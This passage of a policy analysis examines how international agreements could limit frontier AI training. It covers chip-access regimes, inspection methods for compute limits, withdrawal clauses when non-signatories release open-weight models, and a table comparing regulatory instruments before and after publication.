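National rules are limited by borders, but the White House Accord leaves larger gaps because neither Thinking Machines Lab nor any developer of the six main open-weight flagship models signed it. It does cover OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, which publish some open-weight models.

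Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines an international system that would use access to chips to bring in outside countries. Each country would regulate its own developers and could refuse to authorise a release that failed independent tests. An international agency would check that countries did so, and countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced chips. This would give China a reason to join, but that reason would weaken as Huawei's chips improve. Belfield sets the threshold for the rules at training runs of 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached that level by October 2026, so a working treaty would need a lower threshold or a test of models' abilities.

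Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how governments could check a limit on training:

1. Inspectors locate the AI chips by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Later chips might prove their own location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world.
2. They set aside sites that are too small for a large training run.
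3. Every other data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors repeat part of that work in a facility both sides trust.
4. The data centre shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a training run of that size would take about 71 million chip-hours, on the same H100 assumption as before. A secret site with 5,000 chips would need 19 months, but four such sites working together would need less than five. Scher and Thiergart expect cheats to spread training out like this, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small data centres. They think inspections could start immediately but that most of the technical methods need years of development.

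Checking how people use a finished model is harder, because inspectors need to know about every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This is impossible once a developer publishes the weights. Inspectors would then have to find groups of eight chips, rather than groups of thousands, among huge numbers of ordinary servers. They could still detect large deployments, such as 30,000 research agents, which would need at least 2,400 chips. They could also restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, which hinders training but still allows a model to answer text requests.

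Because of these limits, testing models before publication is the most useful subject for talks between the United States and China. The two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Reuters. Amodei thinks tests must be global to work, and that Beijing might cooperate at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

### Whether an outsider's release should end an agreement

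An agreement also needs a rule for what happens when somebody outside it catches up. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between NATO members and China to cap training compute. He recommends that the cap last five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

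Finke bases the notice period on the case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would be free to respond before that country got ahead. If no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, because countries have used such clauses controversially. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

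Published weights could make a four-month notice period too long, because a newcomer could start from Kimi K3 and use its computing power to improve it, without waiting to build a data centre large enough for a full training run. The notice period suits an agreement among American labs even less. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier. If Moonshot kept its pace while the labs made no progress, it would catch up in 93 days. To be free of the agreement by then, the labs would have to give notice about four weeks before the slowdown began.

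Countries could not safely rely on general treaty law to let them leave an agreement if a non-signatory began to catch up. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change. Finke suggests that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify as such a change. But negotiators who have watched the progress of Moonshot and DeepSeek could hardly claim that they did not foresee it, so the agreement would need its own withdrawal clause.

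It would be a mistake to let signatories exit an agreement automatically when an outsider releases an open-weight model, even though the trigger would be convenient. Everyone can test such a model, so signatories would seldom disagree about the facts. If the model only matches the signatories' own, any delay on releasing theirs should end, because withholding them no longer keeps the ability from the public. But the release doesn't show that the outsider can go further, and a limit on training still prevents the signatories from building something more dangerous. With automatic exit, opponents of the agreement could also end it by helping an outsider publish a model.

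A better clause would have such a release trigger a quick review. If the outsider had passed the signatories' level and had the chips to continue, the signatories could raise the cap by one step, which Finke's design already allows, and keep the rest of the agreement. They could still withdraw if that was not enough. The notice period should depend on the measured gap, since any fixed number of months will be wrong when the gap changes.

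### Before and after publication

| Instrument | Effect before publication | Effect on published weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and release approval | Can stop or delay a release | None | Voluntary in the US; bills pending |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Require tests and safeguards | Can end official downloads | In force |
| China's export licences | Can stop a release | None | Draft, with registration in force |
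| Bans on use | Reduce the expected market | Bind law-abiding users | DeepSeek barred from US civilian agencies; wider bans proposed |
| Duties on hosts | Few | Can restrict commercial services and large rentals | Ownership checks under the chip rule |
| Chip controls | Slow training | Limit large deployments and new training | In force; stricter versions proposed |
| Distillation sanctions | Slow training | None | Bill pending |
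| Treaty inspections | Can check large training runs | Can find large deployments but not small copies | No agreement |

Only rules that apply before a model's weights are published can keep a dangerous ability away from a small group with one server. For most flagship open-weight models, the Chinese government has the power to set such rules. Its draft licences could work as a release test if officials examined what a model can do as well as who would receive it. After publication, chip controls and duties on hosts can still limit uses that need thousands of chips, such as AI-driven research.
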